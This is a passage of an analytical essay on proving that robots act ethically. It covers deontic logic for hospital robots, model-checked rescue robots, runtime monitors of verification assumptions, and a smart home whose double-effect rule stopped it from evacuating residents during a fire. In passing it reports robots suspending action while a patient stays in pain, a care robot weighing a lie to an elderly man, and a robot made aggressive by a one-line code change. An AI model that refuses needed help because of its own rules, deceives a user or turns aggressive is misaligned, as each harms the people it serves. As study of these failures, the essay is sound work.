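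The ranking is also stipulated. O* requires both robots to behave well, and (+!!) labels the outcome in which they both do, so the code and the ranking express the same preference. If an administrator attached (+!!) to the combination of ended life support and withheld medication, the same queries would select J*, and the proof would be just as valid. The example is a fair illustration of the method, which could help with a real code of several thousand rules, where nobody could see at a glance which outcomes follow. But the proof is not evidence that O* is the right code, because whoever set the ranking had already made that judgment.

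The example also shows that suspending action whenever the prover has no answer is safe only where doing nothing is safe. While R2 waits for its overseers to confer, H2 remains in pain, and O forbids this delay.

### From "ought" to "does"

Step 3 of the derivation needs a premise of its own. The codes contain only "ought", while the ranking is about what the robots do. Bringsjord and colleagues connect the two with this formula, where r is either robot:

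Ought(r, Ought(r, P)) → Does(r, P)

An obligation is called stringent if the agent also ought to see to it that it has that obligation. Someone may be obliged to arrive at a meeting on time, but the obligation is more demanding if they also ought to see to it that they are obliged to. According to the formula, the robots fulfil all their stringent obligations. The codes impose only single "oughts", so the argument works only if we also assume that these obligations are stringent.

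The paper calls the formula a "natural and key assumption" and later suggests that it has the same form as the theorem of ordinary modal logic that if P is possibly necessary, then P is necessary. The resemblance is weak, because both sides of that theorem concern necessity. Its nearest counterpart here would be that if a robot ought to be under an obligation, then it is under that obligation, which is still only a claim about obligation.

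The definitions of Horty's operators, given in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021), show why nobody can prove the formula from the logic alone. An available action is optimal if no other action is at least as good whatever the other agents do and better in at least one case. The agent ought to see to it that P if every optimal action guarantees P. What an agent ought to do therefore depends on which actions are available, not on which one it takes. In one of Shea-Blymyer's examples, an agent has two actions, and only the better one guarantees the required result. The agent ought to bring about that result even in the futures where it takes the other action and fails to do so.

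With these definitions, stringent obligations are the same as ordinary obligations. If an agent ought to do something, that obligation holds whichever action it takes, so every optimal action trivially guarantees it. The formula therefore amounts to "whatever a robot ought to do, it does". Yuko Murakami, who worked out the axioms of Horty's logic, retells the hospital example in a talk. *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (Murakami 2007) lists, as a key assumption that the programmers coded in, that the robots "in fact deliver".

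The paper's English summary also replaces "ought" with "does". Under the formula for O*, R1 ought to see to it that life support continues, but the accompanying translation states that H1's life is sustained. The translation of J* also assigns the delay in pain relief to R1, although the formula assigns it to R2. These are small errors in an informal summary, but the method is meant to give overseers explanations in ordinary English, and an overseer who read only the English would miss them.

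Later work from Bringsjord's laboratory treats the gap as a real danger. In their 2019 lecture slides, *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, Bringsjord and Giancola discuss akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgment. An akratic robot believes that it ought to do one thing, desires to do another, knows that it can't do both, and does the second because the desire overrides the belief. Such a robot would be a counterexample to the 2006 premise. Bringsjord and Giancola warn that a poorly engineered robot could have a purely intellectual form of akrasia, and that one lapse by a military robot might affect millions of people.

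The same slides present a richer logic with separate operators for belief, knowledge, intention and obligation. If an agent believes it has an obligation, one rule infers that it intends to act. Another rule infers from that intention that the agent perceives the action as it happens. The step from "ought" to "does" is therefore built into the rules of inference, where it is harder to notice than a premise and no easier to verify in a machine.

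Engineers can try to narrow the gap. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord warn that ethical control will be "at best dangerously brittle" unless engineers build it into the operating system. If every motor command had to pass through the prover, a team could try to verify the code between the prover's answer and the command, much as Klein's team verified seL4. If they succeeded, the premise would cover only the hardware and any software left unverified.

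Another response is to ask a weaker question. In *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, Ulrich Furbach, Claudia Schon and Frieder Stolzenburg re-encoded the hospital example in standard deontic logic, without a premise about stringent obligations. In this logic, P ought to be the case if it holds in every ideal world, meaning every possible world in which people and robots meet all their obligations. They used the prover Hyper to look for an ideal world in which O* is the code in force and the best outcome fails. No such world exists, and O* is the only code that passes this test. Hyper and another reasoner, Pellet, each took about 2.6 seconds.

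This query tests what holds in ideal worlds, and the actual world need not be one, although *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* describes it as a test of whether the best outcome "will come to pass". All the formulas can be true in a hospital where O* is in force and the first robot ends life support anyway. The two encodings give the same answers to the four queries, which also suggests that the example makes little use of the features for which Bringsjord's team chose Horty's logic.

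### A surgeon who doesn't operate

Standard deontic logic has three axioms, with O for "it ought to be that":

- every tautology of ordinary logic
- O(P → Q) → (O P → O Q)
- O P → not O not-P

It also has two rules. The first allows one to infer Q from P and P → Q. Under the second, if P is provable from the axioms alone, then O P is provable too. The second rule doesn't apply to ordinary facts, so the fact that a patient is in pain does not imply that the patient ought to be in pain.

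The third axiom, which made the hotel robot's two rules contradict each other, also causes problems when someone fails in a duty. Bringsjord and colleagues give an example that goes back to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm in 1963. In it, s stands for "Jones performs lifesaving surgery" and t for "Jones tells the patient that he will operate".

1. O s: Jones ought to operate.
2. O(s → t): it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient.
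3. not-s → O not-t: if he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. not-s: he doesn't operate.

By the second axiom, line 2 implies O s → O t, and line 1 then gives O t. Lines 3 and 4 give O not-t. By the third axiom, O t implies that O not-t is false, so the four lines are inconsistent.

If Jones neglects a duty to operate on a patient, he also has a duty not to mislead the patient. Bringsjord and colleagues would bet that this situation has occurred in some hospital. Logicians call the second duty contrary-to-duty because it arises from a breach of the first. Standard deontic logic cannot represent what is best given that Jones won't operate, because it has a single set of ideal worlds and he operates in all of them.

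In classical logic, a contradiction implies everything, so once Jones's case is in a robot's store of facts, the robot can prove that any action is permissible, including ending life support. A proof checker would accept the proof. The prover could also prove that the action is forbidden, but a robot that looks only for proofs of permission would never find that out. The proof requirement is meant to be very strict, but it would block no action once somebody had already done wrong.

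Searching for contradictions first would help, though it would leave another robot suspended. Proofs about situations without a breach are also unaffected, as long as the premises remain consistent. But whether a breach has occurred depends on what surgeons, nurses and machines did, which the prover can't control.

Bringsjord and colleagues admit three difficulties, the first of which is contrary-to-duty cases, where someone has already failed in a duty. Their two conditions rule out wrongdoing by the robots, so they say the conditions govern only robots in "pristine environments". Even if robots never fail in their duties, people will, and the robots will have to deal with those failures. At the time, the team was working on logics for such cases.

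The premise that robots do what they ought to do makes the problem worse. Suppose O* is in force, R2's gripper jams, and H2's drug arrives late. O* and the premise together imply that R2 sees to it that the drug arrives on time, but the ward's records show that it was late. Any deontic logic that uses classical inference lets the prover derive anything from this contradiction, including that the night ended in (+!!).

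Without that premise, Horty's logic works better than the standard system, but it can still produce a contradiction. Shea-Blymyer discusses two rules for holiday cottages: there must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. Horty's logic has a conditional "ought" that compares only the futures in which there is a fence, so the two rules are consistent as long as the owner can still avoid having one. If the owner can no longer prevent a fence, every available action guarantees one. By the definition of "ought", the owner then ought to see to it that there is a fence, which contradicts the first rule.

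### Choosing a logic by trying it out

In *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) expect the search for the most suitable deontic logic to remain open for quite some time, so their framework, LogiKEy, is designed to let users swap one logic for another and test each on examples. It has three layers: logics, ethical or legal theories written in those logics, and applications. Users encode the logics and theories in higher-order logic, a very expressive classical logic for which good provers and model finders already exist. If an example gives an absurd answer, users can change the theory or the underlying logic.

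One of their examples comes from European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully, and it must erase data that it has processed unlawfully. Under a separate agreement, it must keep data that it has processed lawfully. In the example, the company has processed Peter's data unlawfully. This has the same structure as Chisholm's case, with lawful processing in place of the surgery and keeping the data in place of telling the patient.

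In standard deontic logic, the model finder Nitpick finds no situation in which all these sentences are true, and a prover derives a contradiction within a few milliseconds. The provers then prove that the company ought to erase Peter's data and also ought to keep it. They also prove an obligation to kill Mary, although the file contains nothing about her except her name.

Benzmüller and colleagues repeat the test in Åqvist's system E, a logic in which every obligation has a condition. Q is obligatory given P if Q holds in all the best worlds among those where P holds. The duty to keep the data now concerns the best worlds among those where the data are processed lawfully, and the duty to erase them concerns the best among those where they are not, so the two duties no longer conflict. Nitpick finds a situation in which all the rules and facts hold, and another in which there is no obligation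 to kill Mary.

This is a good reason to prefer system E to standard deontic logic for rules that people are likely to break. But it is an inductive reason, because users come to trust a logic after it gives acceptable answers on the examples they have tried, and it may get the next one wrong. The deductive approach to trust therefore relies on the inductive one both for its choice of logic and for the premise that robots do what they ought to do. Someone also has to recognize wrong answers, and some are harder to spot than a duty to kill Mary.

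One candidate is Ross's paradox. In standard deontic logic, "you ought to mail the letter" implies "you ought to mail or burn the letter", because mailing it makes the "or" statement true. The inference is also valid in the version of Horty's logic that Shea-Blymyer describes, since an action that guarantees mailing the letter guarantees mailing or burning it. The inference creates no contradiction, so a consistency check would not detect it. According to *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges*, people usually dismiss the paradox as a side effect of how "or" works in natural language. This seems right for a robot that also satisfies the original obligation, but a planner that treated the derived obligation as a separate instruction could comply by burning the letter.

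Replacing one logic with another can also be difficult in practice. A student working with LogiKEy encoded a temporal logic of the same family as Horty's, and the model finders returned no result on comparable examples. Benzmüller and colleagues attribute this to the logic, which requires infinite models, while the tools search only for finite ones. So the available tools may be unable to check consistency in a logic that represents agents and time more faithfully.

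### Soda cans and missing facts

Even with a perfect ethical code in a perfect logic, the robot would still depend on its information. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, gives the example of a robot whose only ethical rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The rule is simple enough for the robot to reason about flawlessly, but the red tower in the room belongs to someone who is absent, and the robot needs to know whether the tower is its operator's to apply the rule correctly.

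When the operator orders the robot to knock down the red tower of cans, it refuses. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight. It drives into the tower, because nobody had programmed in the fact that going straight knocks down whatever is in front of it. A programmer can add that fact, but the robot might still knock down the red tower if that tower is hidden behind another one or if a neighboring tower falls onto it. A robot that tried to consider every consequence of an action would never act. Deciding which consequences it must consider is part of what researchers call the frame problem.

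In the hospital example, ending life support is a single symbol with no connection to any movement of the robot's arm. Suppose someone asks R1 to free a wall socket for a cleaning machine. If none of R1's formulas represent the fact that the ventilator uses that socket, the prover may output a valid proof that unplugging it is permissible, and H1 would lose her life support as a result.

Briggs also imagines an operator who lies. One version of the robot believes everything it hears, so the operator tells it that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is green. The next version trusts its own sensors, so the operator instead claims that the owner has given the tower away. A third version stops believing anyone who has given an unethical order. It resists the liar, but it is also useless to an honest user who gave such an order because they forgot which tower was which. In each case the robot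 reasons correctly from what it believes. Briggs concludes that it would also need to infer people's beliefs and intentions.

Bringsjord's laboratory later studied the related problem of conflicting reports. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) consider an artificial agent that must solve an ethical problem using reports from many other agents. The agent must decide which reports to accept before it can prove anything from them.

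More facts and a richer logic also make proofs slower, which is the second difficulty that Bringsjord and colleagues admit. They estimate that the code, the general truths and the facts about the site would total no more than four million formulas, and they argue that provers could already handle sets of that size fast enough once the domain is known. The laboratory's later layered system, presented by Bringsjord and Giancola, is more cautious. A fast, shallow layer first judges whether a situation calls for ethical deliberation. If it does, the system looks for a similar past decision and turns to slow logical proof only when that fails. This is a sensible way to save time, but most actions would go ahead without a proof, and the guarantee would depend on how well the shallow layer recognizes an ethical problem.

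The third difficulty is scope. Bringsjord and colleagues say their method does not work where people cannot formulate a code. They strongly recommend against deploying robots in life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can state the governing principles in clear English or another natural language. Even that may not be enough for a proof, because clear English can still leave open which cases a word covers. Benzmüller and colleagues note that legislators often leave concepts vague on purpose, so that people can interpret them in context. LogiKEy lets experts try several precise readings of such a concept and see what follows from each, but they must still choose one before the prover can start.

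## Robots that step in when a person nears danger

The two robots in the intensive-care example were hypothetical, so nobody could compare the proof with real behavior. That comparison is possible for a series of robots from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory that move to stop a person from walking into danger. Roboticists ran them in a small arena, and researchers at the University of Liverpool used a model checker to search formal versions of the robots' decision-making for violations.

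### An action filter that looks ahead

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, added a simulator to a robot's controller. Every half second, an action filter called a consequence engine simulates each action open to the robot to predict what would happen to the robot and to any person nearby. It then scores the danger to each: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision, 10 for a fall into a hole.

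In their illustration a person is walking towards a hole, and a robot nearby has four possible actions.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | the person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | robot and person collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | the person falls into the hole |

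If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action least dangerous to the person, which here means moving ahead and to the right and bumping into them. A filter that could only veto harmful actions might have forbidden the collision and left the robot standing still while the person fell.

The physical robots were small, wheeled e-pucks, and other e-pucks played the people. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. A camera system tracked all the robots, and the simulator ran on a laptop because it needed more computing power than an e-puck has. The "humans" couldn't detect the hole, but they steered away from anything their infrared sensors picked up, so the robot could divert one by getting in its way.

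The program on the e-puck chose between possible destinations by giving each a weighted total, rather than by applying the two-part rule directly. The total took into account how close the robot would be to its goal, whether anyone would be in danger, and how close the robot would be to an endangered "human". The robot headed for the destination with the highest total.

The robot diverted the "human" every time when there was only one in the arena. Winfield and colleagues then added a second "human", with both starting at the same distance from the hole, and ran the experiment 33 times. The robot saved at least one of them in 19 runs (about 58%), including 3 (9%) in which it saved both. It saved neither in the other 14.

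In one run described in detail, the scores favored neither "human", and the robot tried to rescue both at once and reached neither. When it did save someone, it was because of noise. The e-pucks never started from exactly the same positions at exactly the same moment, so the simulation sometimes showed danger for one "human" slightly earlier, and the robot set off towards that one. If time remained, it then saved the other. The outcome of these runs depended largely on small chance differences in timing that no ethical rule covers.

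### The same idea on a grid of 25 squares

The Liverpool researchers' model checker for agent programs needs a program written in Java with a finite number of states, and the arena experiment met neither requirement. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, therefore rewrote the filter and its surroundings in less than a week. They also replaced the weighted total with a strict order of priority. The new filter keeps the actions with the lowest total danger to humans and, among those, the ones with the lowest danger to the robot. The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

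The model represents the arena as a five-by-five grid of squares with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The checker confirmed that the robot always reaches its goal. It couldn't confirm that the humans never fall into the hole, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and a human who is about to step into it, and the robot would fall in before reaching the human. Dennis and colleagues therefore verified a weaker property, that whenever the robot believes that human 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to human 1, it never believes that human 1 has fallen into the hole. They verified the same property for human 2.

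They also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. According to PRISM, human 1 never falls into the hole, and human 2 falls with probability 0.71875.

So the same theorem holds for both humans, although one is perfectly safe and the other usually falls. It holds for human 2 because the property applies only if the robot has a safe path to the human while the human is in danger. When human 2 falls, the robot has had no such path.

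The path is missing because of the robot's own first move. The filter detects danger only when a human is next to the hole, and the humans need at least one step to get there. At the start, every action therefore looks equally safe for them, and the robot correctly follows all its priorities as it goes to the safe square nearest its goal. That square is in a far corner, where the hole blocks the way to human 2. Dennis and colleagues list this among the filter's limits. The filter simulates one action at a time, so it cannot account for the fact that a harmless move may leave only bad options later.

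Their probabilities can be set beside the results from the arena.

| | E-pucks, 33 runs | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one "human" stays out of the hole | about 58% | always |
| Both stay out of the hole | 9% | about 28% |

The grid gives the better result in both rows. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how crude the grid is. Its robot can cross the whole world in one step, while an e-puck needs time to drive. The humans on the grid hesitate at random, while the e-pucks representing humans drove steadily towards the hole and differed only in their exact starting times and directions. The change from a weighted total to strict priorities may also have contributed. PRISM's figure is exact, but only for a world with 25 squares and humans who hesitate at random, so the 33 arena runs are a better basis for predicting the next one.

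Dennis and colleagues also verified the filter without a grid. They gave it four unnamed actions and had the checker attach every combination of four bad outcomes to each: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations per action and 65,536 cases in total. In every case, the filter selects an action predicted to put the human in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do the same. They proved similar results for the other outcomes.

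The proof shows that the program ranks outcomes in the intended order whatever the simulator predicts, so the theorem would hold even for a robot whose simulator was always wrong. The theorem also covers only one decision at a time. A robot that decides again every half second could choose correctly each time and still turn back and forth between two people until it was too late to help either.

### Asimov's laws on a walking robot

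The mismatch between grid and arena influenced the design of the next robot. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, concluded from it that it is hard to extract an accurate model of a decision module when its Python code is mixed in with the rest of the robot's program. They wrote a Python library for BDI agents, used it to build a separate module for all the ethical decisions, and added a translator that automatically turns the module into a model for the checker. The model therefore comes from the code on the robot instead of being written as a new program, as the grid version was.

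The robots were NAOs, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, and one played the human. Bremner and colleagues used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as the code of ethics. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. The team chose these laws because they are simple and well known, and it doesn't claim that real robots should follow them.

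The robot's ordinary controller proposes places to go. For each one, a simulator predicts how close the human and the robot would come to danger and how far the robot would end up from its ordered destination. If every proposal leaves the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points on the human's expected path where the robot could step in. The decision module then compares the options, first by danger to the human, then by distance from the ordered destination, and finally by danger to the robot.

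Each of these measures has a threshold beyond which the module ignores differences. With the danger threshold at 1.5 metres, for example, an option that leaves the human 2 metres from danger counts as no worse than one that leaves them 3 metres away. Setting the thresholds is partly an ethical choice, because a large threshold for the robot's own danger would make it more likely to protect itself.

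The team tested the robot in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with a dangerous object, A, and a safe one, B. When the robot's own goal was A and nobody was at risk, it went to B. When the "human" ordered it to A, it went to A. When the "human" started walking towards A, the robot moved to intercept it. The "human" had instructions to stop if another robot came within half a metre, so it stopped, and the robot went on to B. In another trial, the robot had orders to go to A while the "human" was also heading there. It intercepted the "human" first, then went to A.

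In a fifth trial, the team turned on two extra rules ranked below the three laws. One favors interception points that the robot would reach well before the human. The robot then met the "human" closer to the danger, but directly on its path. In the earlier rescues it had arrived from the side, because the simulator's estimates of the robots' walking times were inaccurate. The robot recalculated its plan about once a second, which was enough to make up for the error. A proof about the decision module could not have shown that the estimates were inaccurate or that recalculating would make up for it.

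Bremner and colleagues report each experiment as a single demonstration trial, which they describe as representative of several with the same settings. They give no success rate to compare with the e-pucks' 58% and 9%. Four cameras tracked reflective markers on the robots and supplied every position, including those used by the half-metre stopping rule. The robot therefore didn't have to turn its own sensor data into symbols, a task that is much harder for a car on a public road.

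### Three theorems about choosing a destination

The team verified three properties of the decision module, one for each law. They compare the destination that the module has chosen with any other on its list:

- The other destination is not better for the human.
- If the other destination is closer to where the human ordered the robot to go, then the chosen one is better for the human.
- If the other destination is safer for the robot, then the chosen one is either better for the human or closer to where the human ordered the robot to go.

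"Better", "closer" and "safer" here mean whatever the module's comparison routines return. The checker supplied every possible result of each comparison and confirmed that the module chose correctly in each case, but it didn't examine the routines themselves. If a programmer reversed an inequality in the routine for human danger, the robot would prefer destinations that leave people closer to harm, and the checker would still confirm all three properties.

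Such a slip is easy to make, and the paper contains one. In the text, the comparison symbol means "is preferable to", but by the formal definition it holds when the destination on its left leaves the human closer to danger. The printed formula for the first law makes sense only under the definition, and the one for the second law makes sense only under the text. This is probably just a misprint, because in the trials the robot did move to protect the "human". The checker could not have shown this, since it would have accepted either version of the routine.

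The module records its choice as a belief that a certain destination is the current task. Another part of the program reads this belief and drives the motors, and the proof doesn't cover that part. The checker also worked on a model of the Python code, whereas for the aircraft agent it had checked the program itself. Bremner and colleagues admit that they accepted the slowness of a checker designed for real programs without getting its main benefit. For full assurance, they recommend a checker that works on Python directly.

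The module in the proof also differs slightly from the one in the arena. The checker examined the module with both an order from the human and the extra rules switched on, while each reported trial included at most one of the two. This probably makes no difference to the three properties, since the extra rules only break ties that the laws leave open.

### What exhaustive checking costs

A module that never chose a destination would satisfy all three properties, just as a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy CompCert's theorem. The team therefore also tried to prove that the module eventually chooses one of three destinations, but the checker quickly found a counterexample.

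The checker had been feeding the module every combination of comparison results, including circular ones in which the first destination beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. A circular result leaves no best option, so the module chooses nothing. Real distances can't be circular in this way, so the team added the assumptions that each comparison is transitive (if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z) and that the overall ranking is also transitive and never places two destinations above each other. With these assumptions, the proof succeeded in about three days.

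Bremner and colleagues warn that such assumptions are not guaranteed to hold in general, but they give informal proofs of the ones used here. These assumptions hold because each comparison in effect treats every value on the good side of its threshold as equal to the threshold and then compares two numbers, and "greater than" is transitive for numbers. The team also assumes that no two destinations get exactly the same score. If two tied for best on every measure, the module could not choose between them.

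The assumptions also made the three main properties feasible to check for three destinations.

| Destinations | Restrictions on the comparison results | States in the model | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no added assumptions | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | no added assumptions | unknown | abandoned after a week |
| 3 | added assumptions | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Going from two destinations to three multiplied the number of states by about 1,400 and the time by more than 5,000, even with the added assumptions. A rough count of the inputs shows why. For each pair of destinations, the checker must consider three comparisons with three possible results each and two with two possible results each, or 108 combinations. The human may or may not be close to danger, which doubles the total. Two destinations form one pair, which gives 2 × 108 = 216 combinations. Three destinations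 form three pairs, which gives 2 × 108³, or about 2.5 million.

In the rescue trials the module had five destinations to compare, the two objects and the three interception points. That makes ten pairs and, without the added assumptions, about 4 × 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to search exhaustively. Bremner and colleagues say that three destinations are enough because the planner adds three, but this doesn't seem quite right, since their own account of the rescue lists five. The gap is probably harmless. The module picks a destination only if it beats every other one, so a short proof, by hand or in a theorem prover, should establish the three properties for any number of destinations, whereas exhaustive search covers only the numbers that have been run.

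### Acting for the right reasons

Bremner and colleagues believe their machine is the first formally verified ethical robot, and add in a footnote that this was in a simple laboratory scenario. They argue that a proof can establish that the robot acts "for the right reasons", but that no proof can guarantee its choices turn out well, because the world is so unpredictable. They don't claim that it always protects people.

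*Verifying autonomous systems* defends this position more fully. Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out that we judge people similarly. We say that someone behaved safely if they considered the information they had and competently chose the safest option they could see. Fisher and colleagues also think it matters, especially to the public, whether a robot caused danger accidentally or knowingly. A proof about the robot's decisions can rule out that it knowingly caused danger, if the running program matches the verified one.

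They also point out that regulators certifying an aircraft usually assume the pilot will try to keep it safe, because they cannot examine a pilot's intentions in detail as they can a program's. If a proof replaces an assumption that regulators used to make without evidence, the safety case improves, even though the proof does not show that the attempt to stay safe will succeed.

Checking decisions also finds real faults. Fisher and his co-authors tried to prove that the agent controlling a satellite would always eventually get onto its intended path. The attempt failed and led them to several bugs. In one, the satellite received an order to move elsewhere while it was recovering from a fault, and tried to go to two places at once. The e-puck had a similar problem when it tried to save both "humans".

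The NAO robot also had a recorder that logged its beliefs, its options and their scores, and its choice. After an accident, an investigator could use the log to tell whether the robot had mispredicted where the person was going, or had predicted this correctly but chosen a bad action. If the proof applies to the running code, a bad choice is already unlikely, and the investigator can concentrate on the robot's information, its movements and the laws themselves.

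One weakness in the comparison with people is that we expect a lifeguard to stay within reach of the swimmers as well as watch them. We would blame a lifeguard who wandered to the far end of the beach because nobody was drowning yet, even though that choice was reasonable given their beliefs at the time. The robot on the grid did much the same when it went to the corner. If "the right reasons" means only that each choice fits the agent's current beliefs and priorities, the standard is too weak for a machine meant to rescue people.

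### Jilk's objection

In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) argues that such proofs confuse intentions with actions and outcomes. He imagines an agent containing a small component with two possible outputs, one meaning "choose a good action" and the other "choose a bad action". Its developers could easily prove that the component always outputs the first. The agent would then have provably good intentions, but its behavior would depend entirely on what the rest of the program did with that output.

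Jilk accepts that the approach of Fisher and his co-authors isn't empty in this way. But he objects that it makes verification manageable by "leaving out the hard part", which is how the agent interprets what it perceives and carries out what it decides. He argues that a symbol in a program can't refer to the real world by logic alone and needs grounding.

One of Jilk's examples is the rule "never kill a human". Even a system that can reliably tell humans from everything else still needs a definition of killing. A list of methods and weapons will never be complete, and an agent that gains from someone's death will find a method that isn't on the list. A more abstract rule, such as "do not be the cause of a human's death", leaves the same difficulty in defining "cause". Jilk adds that an agent may change its intentions while carrying them out, so even a well-grounded intention may not lead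 to the intended action.

The NAO experiments show how much grounding a simple phrase like "in danger" can need. The robot judges whether a "human" is in danger by simulating it walking in a straight line to whichever object lies closest to the human's current direction. The experimenters had told the robot which object was dangerous. A "human" who is standing still has no inferred destination, so the robot classes it as safe. Danger at first meant being within 1 metre of the dangerous object, but the team reduced this to half a metre for the fifth trial because the arena was small. The formula for the first law is the same with either distance.

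The successful rescues also depended on the robot being faster than the "human", which walked at about 2 centimetres per second while the robot moved at about 4. If the team had swapped the speeds, the robot would often have arrived too late. In those cases, every option would have left the "human" in danger, the module would have picked the least bad one, and all three properties would still have been true. An adult walks at more than a metre per second, at least 25 times as fast as this robot.

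Jilk is therefore right that a proof about choices doesn't by itself establish how likely a rescue is. In the grid model, for example, the same theorem held for a human who never falls and for one who falls 72% of the time. But he is arguing against claims of certainty about general artificial intelligence, meaning systems that have to cope with any environment. He accepts that a limited and abstract form of verification can be useful for systems in a "narrow and regulated domain", and a laboratory arena with two objects in it is a very narrow domain.

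In such a place, someone could write down the assumptions that connect a good choice to a good outcome. The cameras must report positions accurately, the "human" must walk straight and stop when something gets in its way, and the robot must be fast enough. They could then try to prove that the "human" stays out of danger, as Fisher and his co-authors did with their stronger theorem about the earthquake robot. Bremner and colleagues didn't attempt this, so their evidence that the robot actually protects the "human" comes from the trials.

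### Monitoring the assumptions

Verification researchers can partly answer Jilk by checking the assumptions while the machine is running. *Recognising assumption violations in autonomous systems verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) presents a method in which engineers write a formal description of the events that the environment can produce. The model checker uses this description as its model of the environment, and a runtime monitor compares it with what the deployed system encounters. If an event violates the description, the monitor reports that the verification no longer applies, and the machine can stop or hand control to a person.

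This removes one common source of error, since the monitor and the proof can't rely on different versions of the assumptions. The examples Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) archived under the same title are two cruise-control agents, so they don't show how well the method would work for a robot that rescues people. Bremner and colleagues suggest using the method to check the assumptions they added.

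For the NAO robot's three properties, however, a monitor would have very little to check. The added assumptions require only that the comparisons be consistent with each other. A person who ran past the robot or walked around it would violate none of them, because the proof holds whatever people do. A useful alarm would require the stronger theorem about outcomes, with its assumptions about walking speed, straight paths and stopping.

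Even then, some alarms would come too late. A monitor couldn't detect that a person doesn't stop for robots until the robot was already in their way. If someone was walking too fast for the robot to catch, though, the monitor could detect it within a second or so, and the robot might still have time to call out a warning. Like a monitor for the hotel robot, it would need a separate source of data, because positions from the same four cameras wouldn't reveal the cameras' errors.

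The proof also stops applying if somebody later changes the code or the priorities. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) made a helpful NAO robot competitive or aggressive by changing a single line of code. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) object that engineers often keep evidence from development separate from evidence gathered while a system is in use, and that the resulting safety arguments can't adapt when the system changes.

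## A smart home that would not evacuate during a fire

The proofs about the NAO robot took Asimov's laws as given. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024), two of the researchers behind those proofs, describe a case where the ethics itself caused the failure. A smart home program could turn on the lights and try to evacuate the residents, but when there was a fire at night, it did not try to evacuate them. The program correctly applied the conditions its developers had chosen, and those conditions ruled out the evacuation.

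### Five conditions for double effect

The developers had chosen the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and concerns actions with both good and bad consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that the principle distinguishes causing a grave harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end from causing it as a means to that end. In the usual example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The principle can permit the diversion because the one death does nothing to save the five.

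Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, present a software library that checks this principle automatically. A programmer lists the available actions, their possible consequences, and equations for what causes what. The programmer also gives each item a utility, a number for how good or bad it is, and states which consequences each action is intended to have. An action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

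1. The action itself has a utility of at least zero.
2. No intended consequence has a negative utility.
3. At least one intended consequence has a positive utility.
4. No consequence with a negative utility is a means to one with a positive utility.
5. The utilities of the action's consequences add up to more than zero.

For condition 4, HERA uses a simple test of causation. X causes Y if both happen and Y would not have happened without X. The program sets X to false, leaves the other equations unchanged, and recalculates to see whether Y still happens.

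One of Lindner and colleagues' examples is a care robot that has to get the elderly, unmotivated Mr. Smith to exercise. The robot considers telling him, falsely, that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails. The false belief has a utility of −1, but it would motivate him to exercise and so become healthy, which has a utility of +5. The lie meets every condition except condition 4, which it breaks because he would not become healthy without the false belief. Many people would agree that the robot shouldn't lie to him, so here the formal version gives the result one would want.

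### How lighting became a forbidden means

Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, rebuilt HERA as a system called Juno, whose agents a model checker can examine. The smart home ran on Juno. Dennis and Fisher print a simplified version of its model with four equations:

- The lights are on if the home turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
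- People leave the house if the home attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave the house or there is no danger in it.

Having the lights on has a utility of −1 because it uses resources, and people being safe has a utility of +10. The home has four options when there is a fire in the house and no daylight.

| Option | Do people get out? | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
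| Do nothing | no | 0 |
| Turn on the lights | no | −1 |
| Attempt an evacuation in the dark | no | 0 |
| Turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation | yes | −1 + 10 = 9 |

A utilitarian program, which picks the highest total, would choose the last option. Under double effect, the program has to check whether anything bad is a means to something good. If the lights were off, people couldn't see, so they wouldn't leave and wouldn't be safe. The lights being on is a cause of their safety and has negative utility, so this option breaks condition 4, as the lie to Mr. Smith did.

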